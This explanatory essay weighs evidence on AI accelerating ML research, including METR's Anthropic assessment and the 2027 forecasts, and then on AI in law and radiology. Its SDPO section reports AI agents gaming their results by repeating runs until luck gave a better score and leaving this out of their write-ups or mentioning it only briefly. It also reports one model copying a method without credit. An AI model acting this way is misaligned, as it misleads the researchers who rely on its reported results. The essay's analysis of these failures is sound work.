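Laypeople mostly notice the code and the write-up. To them, a program that runs hundreds of experiments and then produces a paper with equations, graphs and references looks like a working scientist. An experienced researcher reading the same paper judges the other three parts. If the paper reports that a new training method scores two points higher than the old one, the researcher will want to know whether anyone needed a better method for that task, whether both methods were tuned equally carefully, and how much the score varies between identical runs.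 If it varies by three points, the improvement may be due to chance.

### Machine-written papers in 2024 and 2025

*The AI Scientist* (2024) presented a system built by the company Sakana that generated ideas, designed experiments, wrote papers and reviewed them. It worked in three areas of machine learning. One of its papers was titled *DualScale Diffusion: Adaptive Feature Balancing for Low-Dimensional Generative Models*, a title few outsiders could distinguish from that of a paper written by people.

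Human reviewers assessed papers by two later systems without knowing who had written them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Sakana entered three papers by a second version of its system in a workshop at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that the language-research conference ACL had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main programme. Humans had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

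Acceptance is weaker evidence than it sounds. NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many cheap papers and publicise only the successes. If a poor paper has a one in ten chance of getting in, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is

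1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* the month Sakana's first system appeared. They considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected near-term automation to concentrate on coding. Most thought that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research. Two years later, these views all look about right.

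### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test of whether AI can carry out a whole research project and invent something useful. They chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Post-training follows a model's initial training on a huge quantity of text.

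Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour means one AI chip running for an hour, and neither had internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and continue until they succeeded or gave up. One can write an agent's result as a share of the human gain:

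share = (score of AI's method − score of existing method) / (score of SDPO − score of existing method)

Sol's share was 35 percent on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the share fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen (2026), the full report of the same name, puts Fable 5's share at 2 percent, so small that Owen and Bye describe its method as failing to improve performance.

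Both models exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a better score. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and someone who compares it with a single run of the old method will probably see an improvement. The models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

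The write-ups also gave little acknowledgement to the earlier work behind the new methods, and they contained detailed explanations of how those methods worked even though the methods did little. A layperson would have had no reason to suspect either problem, but an expert would have had to check everything, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models before the test was written up, and these had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where its method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 in a separate run in which it could read the paper. This suggests that a researcher with the right idea must also recognise when a bad result comes from a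 faulty implementation and keep working on it.

The test covers only one invention, and the comparison is harsh because SDPO worked, while many human attempts at a better training method fail. A competent researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might well have done no better than Sol. But one who had read the paper would have had a good chance of reproducing the method, so the later runs are stronger evidence against the claim that AI can already replace researchers.

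### Answering a research question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on research that nobody can score automatically. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, gave each paper's central question to an agent, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would any other submission. The authors had spent months on the same question, and the agent couldn't look up their answer.

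One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table has changed so much that a model trained to make predictions from tables is no longer reliable. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 for AI use, further credits for chips, and web access. They could also get reviews of their drafts from a second AI agent and three outside AI tools.

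The engineering went very well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of GPU-hours. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, the agent found the cause and fixed it. Humans patched one bug in the agent software but otherwise did not help with the technical work. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

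Both papers were still clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent working on tables had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap".

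The main problem was how the agents tested their ideas. The authors recognised several of the ideas as similar to their own first approaches, but the agents tried them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after one failure. If a test is so small that it detects a real effect only three times in ten, a researcher who gives up after one negative result will discard 70 percent of the good ideas. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, so dropping ideas this quickly left them with the weakest. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

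The agents also failed to use the time and money they had. Each spent less than half of its budget for AI use, and both had to be given an extra day after reporting that their papers still weren't good enough. The AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and the second agent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than running a better experiment. Both final papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

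Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not inflate their findings, and they gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason is that Epoch AI had set a score to beat, while these agents had none. The agents also produced a few small findings that interested the authors. One was that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

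Two papers are too few to show how often agents would succeed. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and were among the study's authors. But the AI reviewers' verdicts and the page limit support the same conclusion. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so a badly designed agent program probably didn't cause them.

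### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Both tests measured what AI can do alone. METR, which ran the trials of programmers, asked how much faster a company improves its models when its researchers use AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably making progress at about twice its earlier rate.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR spent eleven weeks on it, until 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic provided free AI use but did not pay METR.

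The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

*R* = (yearly rise since October 2025) / (yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025)

An *R* of 2 means that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

| Basis of the estimate | *R* |
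|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The data included models that Anthropic had used internally but never released, so the public sees only some of the points on the curve. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

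*R* also depends on the earlier period. METR considers it possible that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. It also warns that Anthropic's models now score near the top of many benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure, and that benchmark gains may not carry over to less well-defined work.

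METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that other causes had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. It calls this guess very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

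In informal polls, staff also said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave these polls little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's first trial supports this caution, because the programmers in it thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

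### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, but the cuts leave outsiders unable to check the figure of 80 percent. The published benchmark data alone would fit anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling.

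METR could disclose where a cut affected its conclusions, and its staff disagreed among themselves about the result, which suggests that Anthropic didn't dictate it. However, METR never tried the unreleased models and depends on companies for future access. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the work and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution.

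By August, readers of the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report would already have come away with different impressions, although the numbers were almost the same. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

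### How a laboratory can speed up while its AI has poor judgement

METR's assessment is consistent with the two tests. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that this might change. At Anthropic, people still choose most of the questions and interpret the answers, while agents do the kind of work they did well for Kirgis and colleagues.

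Suppose a researcher can try two ideas a week, and one in ten works. That gives a success every five weeks. Now agents write the code, and the researcher tries six ideas a week. The extra ideas are worse, so only one in fifteen works overall, but successes now come every two and a half weeks. Progress is twice as fast, even though AI did not help choose the ideas.

Anthropic's published figures fit this account. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

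A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger gain in the researchers' own speed, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more training compute. If algorithms improve at a rate *a* and compute grows at a rate *k*, overall progress is *a* + *k*. To double this without faster growth in compute, the rate of algorithmic improvement has to rise to 2*a* + *k*, which is

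2 + *k*/*a*

times its old value. That is 2.5 if compute grows half as fast as algorithms improve, and 3 if the two rates are equal. Allowing for doubt about METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. If compute stays the same, labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive to make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10 times, which is very uncertain but, Cotra notes, close to the staff's figure of 12.

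A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with weak AI judgement. The formula for mathematicians' productivity implies that such a gain would require AI to eliminate 90 percent of a researcher's working time. If choosing questions and interpreting results used to take a fifth of the week and AI can't help with either, the gain can't exceed fivefold.

Cotra's model may require too much, since the acceleration could be nearer 1.3 than 2 and some of it came from other causes. A laboratory might also rely less on judgement by testing ten ideas instead of carefully choosing one. Or the internal models of October 2026 may have had better judgement than Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, the Anthropic models that failed the two tests. The public evidence doesn't show how much each possibility explains, and the details about bottlenecks that METR could not publish might have helped.

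### Can companies train research judgement?

AI companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. This requires a way to score each attempt. Timing a training program can show within minutes whether a model has made it faster, but judging whether a model has chosen a good research question may take months, and experts may disagree.

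In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) doubt that success on tasks with clear scores will lead to explosive progress. They expect fast gains in areas such as efficiency, but think the slowest parts of research will hold back the rest. They acknowledge that they are known for this view, and they recruited collaborators who don't all share it.

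The study by Kirgis and colleagues contains some evidence for the other side. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human authors, so a company could perhaps use AI reviews as the missing score. The researchers write that a reliable AI judge of research could bring quick progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Training on such a reviewer would probably teach a model to please the reviewer, much as Sol and Fable 5 learned to repeat runs until they got a lucky score.

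Another approach would be to train models to rediscover inventions they haven't seen. Epoch AI's test shows how to score part of research judgement, and a company with many unpublished results could set many such tasks. Each attempt would take a lot of compute if 3,000 GPU-hours is typical. The model would also learn to find only the kinds of things that people have already found, though that might be enough for most of the improvements a company needs.

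Others think the dispute matters less than it seems. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that AI research consists largely of optimising software, running training experiments and building interfaces, and that much of this is software engineering. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes in his newsletter Import AI that there is little evidence of AI producing the rare insights that change a field. He expects major changes even if it never does, because better engineering would still let companies move faster with fewer people. That is a weaker claim than a prediction of explosive progress, and METR's assessment supports it fairly well.

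### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

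They begin by calculating how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If overall progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase on a multiplicative scale, the part due to AI is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

which agrees with their figure of 1.7. They then use several methods to project when AI could take over. Extending the trend in "research taste", their term for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. A fuller model, restricted to scenarios that match the figure of 1.7, has a median of February 2027.

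The February date depends heavily on the median scenario's assumption that AI's research taste in September 2026 already equals that of a median researcher. The model derives this from the speed of progress. In the two direct tests, however, agents gave up good ideas after one bad experiment. Internal models may be stronger, but this is still a reason to trust the later dates more. The group's previous model also put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November 2026 below 4 percent. After so large a miss, either the model needs more than a new starting value or METR's estimate is too high.

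Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting. But he points out that forecasters had been too cautious before. Ryan Greenblatt, one of those he cites, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### The lag

It is hard to say when AI's machine-learning research first impressed laypeople. The earliest reasonable date is August 2024, when Sakana's first system appeared, and another is April 2025, the date of its workshop paper. Nobody appears to have surveyed the public about either, and most people probably gave the subject no thought until AI companies began announcing that their models were helping to build the next ones. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese overview of such research, lists several announcements from summer and autumn 2026, including OpenAI's in September that it had achieved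 its goal of an "automated research intern".

Machine-learning researchers write a lot of code, so AI plausibly became useful to them in December 2025, when it became useful to experienced programmers. October 2026 is a safer date, because by then METR had attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

| Clock starts | Useful, if from December 2025 | Useful, if from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
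| Sakana's first system, August 2024 | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Workshop paper, April 2025 | 8 months | 1.5 years |
| OpenAI's announcement, September 2026 | experts first, by 9 months | 1 month |

The weak form of the rule therefore holds for an *L* of a little over two years if *L* is measured from either of Sakana's results. If the public did not take notice until 2026, experts may have benefited first.

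October 2026 is a possible date for transformation at Anthropic, but most machine-learning researchers work elsewhere, often with weaker models and far less compute. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that a university researcher could hand most of the engineering to AI but would still have to supply the judgement. We don't know whether that has changed how most researchers work, so machine-learning research is an unfinished case. If *L* is five years, counted from August 2024, the strong form would have to come true by August 2029. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, companies may by then have less need for the experts the tools were supposed to help.

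## Law and radiology: good test scores and slower change in practice

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed the American bar exam. GPT-4 therefore impressed laypeople in law in the same month as in programming and perhaps mathematics. Nearly four years later, lawyers' work seems to have changed much less than programmers'. Radiology is an older case with a different kind of AI. In 2016 a leading AI researcher said that people should stop training radiologists, but there is now a shortage of them.

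### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Most American states license lawyers using the Uniform Bar Exam, whose score is split equally between 200 multiple-choice questions and eight written tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, in "the top 10% of test-takers". Daniel Katz, one of the four researchers who ran the test, had thought a model might pass the multiple-choice half within 18 months, according to Chicago-Kent's *Just the Beginning*, but GPT-4 passed the whole exam about three months later.

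A percentile depends on who else is in the comparison, and the exam's administrators don't publish any. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no source for the top-10% claim in OpenAI's documents. It fits a chart for the Illinois exam of February 2019, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower than other candidates. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against several groups:

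| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row is the closest to a comparison with lawyers. Martínez estimates that 31 percent of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and that 62 percent score below GPT-4. The share of passing candidates who score below GPT-4 is therefore

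(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 0.45

The abstract of the paper gives the 48th percentile instead, but the main text and this calculation agree on the 45th.

The researchers who ran the test reject the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* Neither side disputes that 298 is a comfortable pass. Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice half 50 times, and GPT-4 answered 75.6 percent of the questions correctly on average, almost exactly the original result. The score for the written tasks is more doubtful because the original graders compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers instead of using the official marking guide, had no training as bar examiners, and at first knew which essays were GPT-4's.

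Even an accurate percentile would be weak evidence of how well GPT-4 could do legal work. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Human candidates also take it without notes, whereas GPT-4 had trained on an enormous amount of text. An employer can reasonably assume that a person who passes knows how to look up a case and would not make one up, but nobody could assume that about GPT-4.

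### Invented cases

In June 2023, three months after the bar exam announcement, a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 for filing legal research from ChatGPT in Mata v. Avianca. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such filings, records ten invented cases in the lawyers' work.

A legal citation always has the same format, so a language model can easily produce a convincing one for a case that doesn't exist. No lawyer knows every past case, and the only way to know that a citation is real is to check it, as Damien Charlotin told AFP (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Before checking, a lawyer is like a layperson looking at a proof, but a search of a legal database can usually show within minutes whether the case exists.

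Charlotin's database grew from 1,398 decisions in May 2026 to 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). But the number per quarter fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. The database gained 936 decisions after early May but contains only 928 from April onward, so some of the additions must have been older cases. Recent quarters may grow in the same way, which could make the fall smaller.

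Charlotin doesn't think invented citations are a major problem, given how few there are. American state courts alone receive about 15 million civil cases a year. However, the database mainly covers filings in which a court noticed the invention. A model's wrong description of a real case is harder to catch, because a quick search will show that the case exists.

Many of the people responsible are laypeople. Of the nine decisions in the database dated 30 April 2026, six involved people representing themselves. In 114 American cases involving lawyers, Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, found that 90 percent of the firms were small or had only one lawyer. Lawyers at these firms may have less money for specialist tools and no colleague to check their work, but the analysis doesn't show how much more often they make such mistakes than lawyers at large firms.

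Experts in more senior roles have made the same mistake. Charlotin lists a Georgia case involving both a prosecutor and a judge, in which the state's highest court cancelled the trial court's order. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

Specialist tools reduce the risk of hallucination by retrieving real legal documents and writing answers from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that still found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in such tools. Answers can also fail in less obvious ways. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a test in which experienced public defenders put 100 questions to Google's NotebookLM. The tool had relevant briefs to draw on, but 66 percent of its answers had problems, such as missing the nuances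 of the legal context.

Courts have become stricter. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that in one case referred to the Alabama State Bar, a lawyer had to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the time it spent dealing with fabrications. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer whom a federal court ordered to produce four cases she had cited. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and at a hearing she offered three other cases before admitting that she couldn't find the four. The court fined her $7,500, and in November 2026 Ohio's supreme court suspended her indefinitely, partly for neglecting other clients.

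These penalties make checking compulsory, but AI can still save time. Suppose a lawyer would need five hours to research and write a brief. With AI, prompting takes 20 minutes and checking 20 citations at five minutes each takes 100 minutes, for a total of two hours. By the inequality for programmers, the tool saves time on average if more than two drafts in five are usable. A lawyer who skips the checks will save even more time on most briefs, but risks a penalty if a judge notices.

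### Trials with law students

Law has more controlled trials than mathematics or CAD, but nearly all the participants have been students. The early trials used GPT-4. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students law school exams with and without the model and found that it helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) asked 59 students to complete realistic legal tasks. GPT-4 made them consistently and considerably faster, but blind graders found only slight and inconsistent improvements in quality.

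Later tools did better. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two tools from 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources. In the study, 127 students each did six assignments, some without AI and some with each tool. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives detailed figures from an earlier version of the paper.

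| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 12 to 28% | 14 to 37% |
| Quality gain, on four of six | 10 to 28% | 8 to 15% |
| Hallucinations in all submitted work | 11 | 3 |

Neither tool improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract the students had to draft. The published paper also reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 percent on five of the six assignments. These gains sound much larger than the time savings, partly because someone who takes 28 percent less time produces 39 percent more per hour at the same quality. Law firms and the researchers' universities paid for the trial, and the AI companies provided only free access.

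Even a few hallucinations matter, because one invented case can lead to a fine in court. If the students divided the work evenly, they used each tool on about 250 assignments, so o1-preview introduced roughly one hallucination for every 23 assignments. The measured times therefore leave out some of the checking that a careful lawyer would have done.

Other trials show that the gains depend on how people use the tools. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an issue-spotting exam. Access to a language model alone did not improve results, and only 26 percent of the students with access used it. With about ten minutes of training, 41 percent used it, and the trained group scored about a third of a letter grade higher than the untrained group. The gain is small, but it shows that a lack of skill or confidence can keep people from benefiting from useful tools.

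Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports a trial with about 100 upper-level students. Those who used AI to combine legal sources did that task 50 to 70 percent better, and they still did better on a later task that everyone did without AI. When all the students then used AI to revise their memos, weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. If the same is true of qualified lawyers, trials with students will overstate how much AI helps the best ones.

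The AI trial closest to real legal work concerns default judgments, in which a court rules for the person suing because the other side hasn't responded. In Los Angeles, only 6 percent of people sued over debts respond. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check over a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4 percent of them because of serious defects, awarded less in 10 percent, and required corrections first in 32 percent.

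An assistant built with a court's judges and attorneys checks each requirement on a list and highlights the passage in the file that supports its answer. In a trial with 66 law students, those using the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster on the average requirement. They made up to 62 percent fewer errors on requirements where they had to search many documents. The highlighting probably explains much of this, because a reviewer can check a quotation in seconds. The students also had more time than court staff do, so the assistant might help the staff more. But checking a form against a list is among the most routine tasks in law, and much legal work has no such list.

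AI can also beat experts at answering some legal questions. Leodex's *Stanford Study* reports a comparison between AI models and 16 law professors on 40 contract law questions. The AI answers won 75 percent of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons. Judges flagged 3.5 percent of the AI answers as potentially harmful, compared with 12 percent of the professors' answers. This test is much more demanding than the bar exam, but it has the same limitation. Both provide the questions, while a practicing lawyer usually has to work them out from a client's incomplete story and a pile of documents.

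There is little evidence about practising lawyers. Worledge and colleagues mention a test in which four software lawyers saved a lot of time, but the test didn't measure changes in accuracy. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) cites a study that gave legal aid workers AI tools for a month, after which 90 percent of respondents said they were more productive. The programmers in METR's study also thought they were more productive, although they were slower.

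### How far lawyers have adopted AI

Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* (2026) reports a survey of 200 lawyers and other legal professionals. More than 80 percent of legal teams said they had broad access to AI tools, but less than a third were very confident using them for legal work. The survey comes from a company that sells AI training and so had an interest in finding a lack of confidence, though the result fits Chen and Bao's trial. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* cites a Northwestern University study in which over 60 percent of federal judges said they used AI tools in their work.

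AI tools are therefore probably useful to lawyers. They save time on several common tasks, and the 2024 tools also improved the quality of the work. A reasonable date for when they became useful is March 2025, when the researchers first reported those results, although lawyers may have benefited earlier from GPT-4's speed. These findings don't show that AI has transformed law. An 80 percent access rate is compatible with most lawyers using AI now and then for a summary or a first draft. Law has no equivalent of METR's difficulty in finding programmers willing to work without AI.

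### Radiology after Hinton's advice

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Deep learning trains a neural network on many examples, such as scans that doctors have labelled as showing cancer or not.

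Hinton was a leading expert on AI but a layperson in radiology. His mistake shows that someone who understands how well a network classifies pictures may not know how much of a doctor's job consists of doing that. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices had more than a thousand entries, about three quarters of them for radiology. Authorisation lets a company sell a product, but it doesn't show that hospitals use the product or that it saves them time.

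Demand for radiologists remained strong. American hospitals were still expanding their radiology training programmes in 2025, and radiologists were among the country's best-paid doctors. Lund University describes breast radiology as a speciality "in short supply". The shortage shows that following Hinton's advice would have been harmful, since doctors who began training in 2016 had qualified by the early 2020s and patients needed them. AI may still have had an effect, because the number of scans may have grown faster than AI could save time.

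### A trial of AI-supported mammography

The strongest evidence about AI in radiology comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women, in equal proportions, to standard or AI-supported breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results.

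In standard screening, two breast radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). In the AI group, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, but the software first gave it a risk score that determined whether a second radiologist would read it too. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent in the trial, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If the reduction came from reading some mammograms once instead of twice, one radiologist was enough for about 88 percent of them, since halving the readings for that share lowers the total by 44 percent.

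The researchers also checked whether screening with AI missed more cancers. They counted interval cancers, cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, after screening failed to detect them. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

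One can work out the rest from a few published figures. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that standard screening had a sensitivity of 73.8 percent, meaning that it found that share of all the cancers. The 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women were the other 26.2 percent, so standard screening must have found

1.76 × 0.738 / 0.262 ≈ 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women

AI-supported screening found 29 percent more, or about 6.4. Its sensitivity was therefore 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or roughly 80.5 percent.

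| Per 1,000 women | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly clears. It was the same in both groups, so screening with AI found more cancers without a higher rate of false alarms.

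Some news reports overstated the results. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12 percent. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

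AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, when they could have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would have been unnecessary. The AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced interval cancers, which suggests that at least some of the extra detection was beneficial, but two years of follow-up is too short to show how many lives it saved.

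MASAI therefore supports a narrower version of Hinton's prediction. One radiologist with AI usually did at least as well as two without it. The trial did not test AI without a radiologist, and it covered one kind of image in one country.

### What slowed each field

An obstacle is a problem of capability if a model that never made mistakes would remove it, and a problem of adoption otherwise.

AI tools are less capable with rare cases. A network learns less about a disease that appears in few of its training images, and a language model may miss what is unusual about a client's situation, as it did for the public defenders. Rare cases also make tests slow and expensive. Breast cancer affected roughly 7 in 1,000 women in the standard group, so even with nearly 106,000 participants, the trial's result on interval cancers was based on about 175 cases. A disease 100 times rarer would have affected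 about seven women in the whole trial, too few to judge whether the AI was good at finding it.

Liability mainly affects adoption. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for every citation in it, whichever tool wrote it, and a doctor may be liable for a missed tumour. These rules exist partly because models make mistakes, so courts and insurers could eventually relax them as models improve, though even a perfect model would not change them by itself. Under the current rules, experts must spend some minimum time checking a model's work, and handing over a whole task is risky.

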